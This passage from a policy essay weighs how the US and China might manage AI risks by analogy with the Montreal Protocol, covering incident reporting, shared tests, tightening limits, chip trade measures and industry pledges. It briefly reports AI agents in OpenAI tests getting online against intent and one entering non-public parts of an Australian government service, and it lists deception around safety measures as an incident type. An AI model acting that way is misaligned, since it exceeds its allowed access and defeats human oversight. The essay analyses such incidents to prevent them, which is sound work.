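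The Montreal Protocol's panels did not need governments to approve their reports line by line, partly because they reported to meetings where governments could change the treaty's limits. The UN panel on AI reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no such limits to change.

Timing is a further difficulty. The UN panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel includes a finding only when there is broad scientific consensus on it. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a week before the main part of the attack on Hugging Face began, and its full report is due in 2027. A small group of American and Chinese scientists working under the new AI dialogue could report more often and would need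 the consent of only two governments, but neither has announced such a group.

### Incident reports and common tests

Every party to the Montreal Protocol reports each year how much of each chemical it makes, imports and exports. The International Health Regulations require countries to warn others of an outbreak. The US–China channel for AI incidents could eventually carry both regular reports and warnings. The two governments mainly need a reliable contact on each side to pass on a warning. To build up shared evidence, they also need to record the same kinds of event in the same way for long enough to see a trend.

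In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) considers the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set them up in 1987, and the American and Russian centres exchange short, formatted messages at any hour about how their governments are carrying out arms control treaties. She thinks a fixed format would make governments work out technical and organisational details they might otherwise avoid.

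But those centres report on weapons that governments own, while private companies hold most of the information about AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. California requires companies to report critical incidents to the state, and a New York law requiring reports within about 72 hours takes effect in January 2027. Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by Greminger's centre, GCSP.

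Even a strict reporting rule would not have produced an early warning last July. OpenAI's monitoring issued its alert three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. If the rule had allowed 72 hours to report, Chinese officials could have read about the intrusion in the news six days before an official message arrived. Early warning would require companies to improve their monitoring as well as their reporting.

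The governments would also have to agree on which incidents count. Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. GCSP's list includes stolen model weights, deception that gets round safety measures and a significant loss of control. Nuclear regulators solved a similar problem with a scale from 0 to 7 that lets them describe any accident in the same terms. An AI scale could grade incidents by the harm done, how long the system ran unchecked and whether anyone could stop it.

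A low threshold for reporting failures would produce better evidence, because small failures are more common than disasters, so trends show up sooner. It would also expose more embarrassing secrets. The two governments could send urgent messages only about the worst cases and exchange a summary of the rest every few months.

None of this was in place by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

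Shared tests could provide evidence before something goes wrong. Bessent expected to exchange testing methods with China, but two governments that run different tests on different secret models learn little about whether they agree. They could start by running the same test on one of China's open-source models, which American officials can already download, so neither side would have to reveal a secret. If the two teams got different results, they could look for the reason.

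MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue limited to this kind of technical exchange, with each side acting for its own reasons and no bargaining over limits. They say the 2024 Geneva talks failed partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials. For the next round, they recommend that senior officials and technical experts attend together.

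Agreed danger levels would be harder to recreate. GCSP finds the same four concerns in many countries: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and systems that their operators cannot control. South Korea, a Chinese standards framework and a draft American bill use training thresholds near 10²⁶ calculations to single out advanced models. This common ground is useful, but it is mostly about which models to examine. Governments would still have to decide which test result should stop a company from training or releasing a model. Loss of control is also the most disputed of the four concerns.

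Shared evidence would raise the more sceptical government's q. Volunteering bad news could also raise p, because it gives a rival some reason to believe the government's other statements. But such reports also expose the sender to blame. Countries that report outbreaks have suffered travel bans, and a government that reports an AI incident might face new sanctions or demands to restrain its companies. The two sides could promise not to respond to reports with sanctions or demands, but a voluntary promise may not survive a crisis. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) gives the example of Russia, which in 2023, after invading Ukraine, stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

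A direct communication link between governments is one of the most achievable tools. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and had it working about two months later. They set up nuclear risk reduction centres in 1987, and the United States and Russia extended them to cyber incidents in 2013. President Obama used this link in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Sending the warning did not require the two governments to trust each other, as long as Putin knew it was genuine.

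### Limits that tighten as knowledge improves

Governments add a chemical to the Montreal Protocol by adopting an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered through an adjustment, which binds every party about six months after formal notice. They may adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority if all efforts at consensus fail, but so far they have always reached consensus.

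Governments used adjustments to turn the original 50% cut in CFCs into a full phase-out for richer countries. In 1990 they set the deadline at 2000, and in 1992 they moved it to 1996. No parliament had to approve these deadlines as a new treaty.

An AI agreement could fix its purpose in the main text and put the details in an annex that technical officials revise. The annex might list the models that need testing, the tests, and the results that would stop a release. The Strategic Foresight Group's proposed compact partly does this by including a compute threshold that governments would review as algorithms improve.

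The adjustment procedure lets governments accept a mild limit, with small c and r, while q is in doubt, and tighten it later if q rises. It does not directly change any term in the model. Such a procedure would suit AI well, because nobody knows where the danger starts.

The speed of AI progress is a serious problem. About 33 months passed between the signing of the Montreal Protocol and the first tighter deadline for CFCs. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would grow about 300-fold in 33 months. If new evidence came just after a yearly meeting and a change took 18 months in all, task length would still grow more than 20-fold before the new limit applied. Task length is not a measure of danger, but officials could easily end up regulating systems that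 companies had stopped using.

The two governments could meet every few months instead, but a consensus rule would give each a veto, and neither would accept majority voting. They could agree that the limit tightens on a fixed schedule unless both vote to keep it where it is. That would give a government worried about future limits a good reason not to sign, particularly one led by a president as wary of international rules as Trump. The repeated tightening of ozone limits also depended on good substitutes, which made each new deadline cheaper to meet than industry had expected. Without them, the parties might have tightened the limits less often.

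### Narrower limits

Governments can look for parts of an activity that are dangerous but bring little advantage, as they did with CFCs in aerosols and nuclear tests in the atmosphere. For AI, The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists proposals to keep AI away from nuclear systems and to require human control over consequential cyberattacks.

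One possible rule would let companies and armed forces train and test AI agents for hacking only on computers with no physical connection to the internet. This isolation would probably have prevented two incidents at OpenAI. In a July test, agents that the company had meant to work offline got online. In June, during another internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes.

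Under the rule, developers would have to build realistic copies of the internet inside the sealed network, and agents that practise only on copies might perform somewhat worse against real targets. But a state would keep most of its ability to attack and defend networks, so r would be much smaller than under a limit on frontier AI as a whole.

The table compares the two kinds of limit, again with invented numbers. The narrow rule removes only 30% of the danger, which lowers B from 100 to 30.

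| | Broad limit on frontier AI | Sealed networks for hacking agents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided (B) | 100 | 30 |
| Cost of restraint (c) | 20 | 2 |
| Loss to the rival (r) | 40 | 3 |
| Value if both restrain, q = 0.8 | 60 | 22 |
| Value of restraining alone | −60 | −5 |
| Lowest p if q = 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Lowest p if q = 0.5 | none (1.2) | 0.33 |

If both states comply, the broad limit is worth almost three times as much as the narrow one, but each state has to be at least 75% sure that the other will comply, compared with 21% for the narrow limit. A government that thinks there is only a 50% chance that the danger is real would reject the broad limit whatever its rival did, but could still accept the narrow one.

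The low p also makes verification easier. Inspectors could not be certain that every hacking agent was offline, because the evidence is inside buildings. But staff interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence together might give a government 21% confidence that all were offline, though not 75%.

The case for this rule is probably stronger than the model implies. In the model, a state acting alone gets no protection, but an American laboratory that seals its own network prevents its own accidents whatever happens in China. The American cuts in CFCs were likewise worth making alone. An agreement would also protect each country against accidents in the other.

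The numbers depend on how much danger the narrow rule removes. If it removed only 5% of the total (B = 5), no amount of trust would justify the sacrifice, even with q at 0.8. Sceptics suspect that most feasible rules would remove similarly little danger. Governments agree most readily to give up what they never planned to do. The activities that worry researchers most, such as using AI to develop more capable AI, are also the ones that could bring the largest lead.

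The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons fits this suspicion. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the United States and China each had their own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and that neither made its policy depend on the other's. They consider the statement a good model for further understandings. Such a statement is easy to agree on, but it prevented little if both governments would have behaved the same way without it.

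Some narrow rules may also not cover the way harm would happen. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could lead to nuclear war by speeding up a crisis, flooding leaders with information and reinforcing their blind spots. A human would still make the final decision in that case, so a rule requiring this would not be enough.

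Governments have also turned down modest commitments. In February 2026, officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, to discuss a non-binding, 20-point declaration on military AI, which called for human oversight of weapons, clear chains of command and careful testing. The United States and China did not sign it, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Trump and Xi reached the understanding that Bessent described nine months later, which suggests that the two governments may prefer to make such commitments to each other than in a large group. But their understanding, unlike the declaration, is not in writing.

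### Trade measures

The Montreal Protocol made it costly for countries to stay out. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and the ban later extended to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could get an exemption by showing that it respected the treaty's limits. The treaty took effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so the threat of lost trade was serious from the start.

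The pressure to join grew as more countries joined. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 10, and losing this trade with each member costs it 0.5. The country is then better off joining once there are more than 20 members. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and fear of losing those markets was probably an important reason.

In the two-rival model, a trade penalty lowers the value of continuing. If a state that restrains itself also imposes a penalty of x on a rival that does not, restraint pays when

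p(qB + x) ≥ c + r

In the earlier example of a likely threat and burdensome restraint, a penalty of 20 lowers the required p from 0.75 to 0.6. When the threat is doubtful (q = 0.5), the same penalty lowers it from an impossible 1.2 to about 0.86. A penalty could therefore make an agreement possible even where reassurance alone would fail.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips looks well suited to enforcing common safety rules because only a few countries control it. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few other suppliers could sell chips and chipmaking machines only to countries whose companies accept those rules. This would put real pressure on countries that depend on imported chips and have no close substitute.

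Threatening to restrict chip sales would put less pressure on China, because the United States already restricts them there for other reasons. A penalty can't influence a country's choice if it applies whatever the country does. The November 2026 chip rule applies to careful and careless Chinese companies alike, so none of them can escape it by becoming safer. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a company from a country outside the treaty could get its products admitted if its government respected the limits.

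To give China a reason to restrain itself, Washington would have to promise to relax its export controls if China complied, and there is little sign of such a promise. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out such a trade and want export controls kept out of the safety talks. So does Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favours tighter controls, although he thinks these need not prevent cooperation on safety. Keeping the two separate may protect the talks, but it also means that the strongest trade measure in AI cannot be used to reward safe behaviour.

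American officials have reason to be cautious about selling chips to China. Refrigerators gave their buyers no military advantage, but chips would help China build the systems that an agreement is meant to limit. Before selling any, the United States would have to be confident that China was complying, and it could not take back what China had learned from using the chips if the agreement failed.

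Access to American chips may also become a weaker incentive to join an agreement over time. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, as they tried to build their own supply. He thought they were "probably many years behind". Trump told reporters on 20 November that if the United States does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, as KJZZ reported. If he carries this out, other countries will have less American computing power to lose by staying outside an agreement.

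China could also impose penalties, and has already used export controls on rare earths against the United States. A system in which each side could hurt the other might be more stable than one run from Washington. But both would have to link these penalties to AI safety alone. They now use them in a wider trade conflict, so it is hard for either side to tell what it could do to get them lifted.

### Payments and shared technology

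In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol met and created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of replacing CFCs in developing countries. The White House opposed the fund until shortly before the meeting. The parties promised $160 million for the first three years, and up to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer and poorer countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. In 1999 the committee agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production in stages. The fund has received about $5 billion in total.

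The fund lowered c for the recipients without changing r, which was enough because r was already small. A payment between the United States and China would work less well because it would shift the cost of restraint from one to the other without reducing the total. Suppose restraint costs each of them 20 and the United States agrees to pay China's share as well. With r at 40, B at 100 and q at 0.8, China would need to be only 50% sure that the United States would show restraint, instead of 75%. But the United States' own cost would double to 40, and it would need to be 100% sure that China would show restraint.

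Technical knowledge is different because whoever shares it can still use it. If a laboratory found a reliable way to control AI agents, it could publish the method at almost no expense, and restraint would become easier for every other laboratory. Tools for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities could also protect both countries.

Companies have so far kept some of these tools from China. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. It gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their defences, and by July the scheme covered 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. The refusal is understandable, because a model that finds weaknesses for defenders can also find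 them for attackers. Triolo calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

Sharing methods of controlling AI agents also has a strategic drawback. If Chinese companies could trust their agents more, they could use them more widely, in the armed forces as well as in business. Ozone negotiators had a milder version of this problem. Indian companies complained about the terms foreign companies offered for licensing HFC-134a technology, but the patent holders were worried about losing sales to a competitor, not about strengthening a military rival.

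Payments could do more to bring in other countries. The UN panel found that most countries, including some advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. A fund could pay for testing laboratories, computing time and protection against cyberattacks for countries that join the agreement. Developing countries want something like this. Before the General Assembly voted on the UN panel's members, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, recalled the group's demand for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in governing AI, according to the United Nations record.

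These countries build few frontier systems, so their membership would do little to reduce the immediate danger. It would matter more later, if they became places where companies could escape the rules. The Multilateral Fund likewise paid for factories in countries whose CFC use was small but growing. For AI, however, the United States and China may prefer to compete for such countries. China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and G7 leaders have discussed a US-led coalition. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes several separate AI meetings within about six weeks in summer 2026. Two rival offers of help would be generous to the recipients, but neither would require the United States or China to restrain itself.

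### Support from AI companies

DuPont came to support limits on the CFCs it made, and some AI executives now also ask for restraint. An open letter in July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei called his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had promised to match it.

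On ozone, American officials pressed for controls while most of industry resisted. In 2026 the positions on AI are partly reversed. Al-Sayed reports that the Trump administration criticised AI developers for "doomerism" and for proposing "globalist governance", and that it argued the United States had to stay ahead of China.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is not legally enforceable and has no Chinese signatories. Chinese officials therefore have no particular reason to believe it will restrain American companies, so their estimate of p stays roughly the same. The accord could still help if the auditors collected comparable records of incidents and the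 companies let the government pass some of them on.

Industry support mostly affects the political part of c. A president who restricts AI expects opposition from rich, influential companies, and that opposition should be weaker if the largest of them have asked for rules. Industry support also removes the excuse that nobody could comply. Evaluators working inside companies could supply some of the information that the US–China channel lacks.

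Companies can't do much more than this by themselves. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers to others, the same dilemma governments face. If several agreed to slow down, they might break American competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. They would need government permission or, better, a rule that applies to all of them.

Sceptics also question the companies' motives. A pause could protect the current leaders from newcomers, and large companies can more easily meet costly testing rules. Amodei's wish to keep restricting chip sales also gave Chinese officials some reason to see his essay as a plan for preserving an American lead. DuPont had commercial motives too, but its support was still useful because by 1988 it had promised to stop making CFCs, and outsiders could check whether it did. To make a comparable promise, an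 AI company would name a kind of system it will not train or run and give outsiders a way to check.
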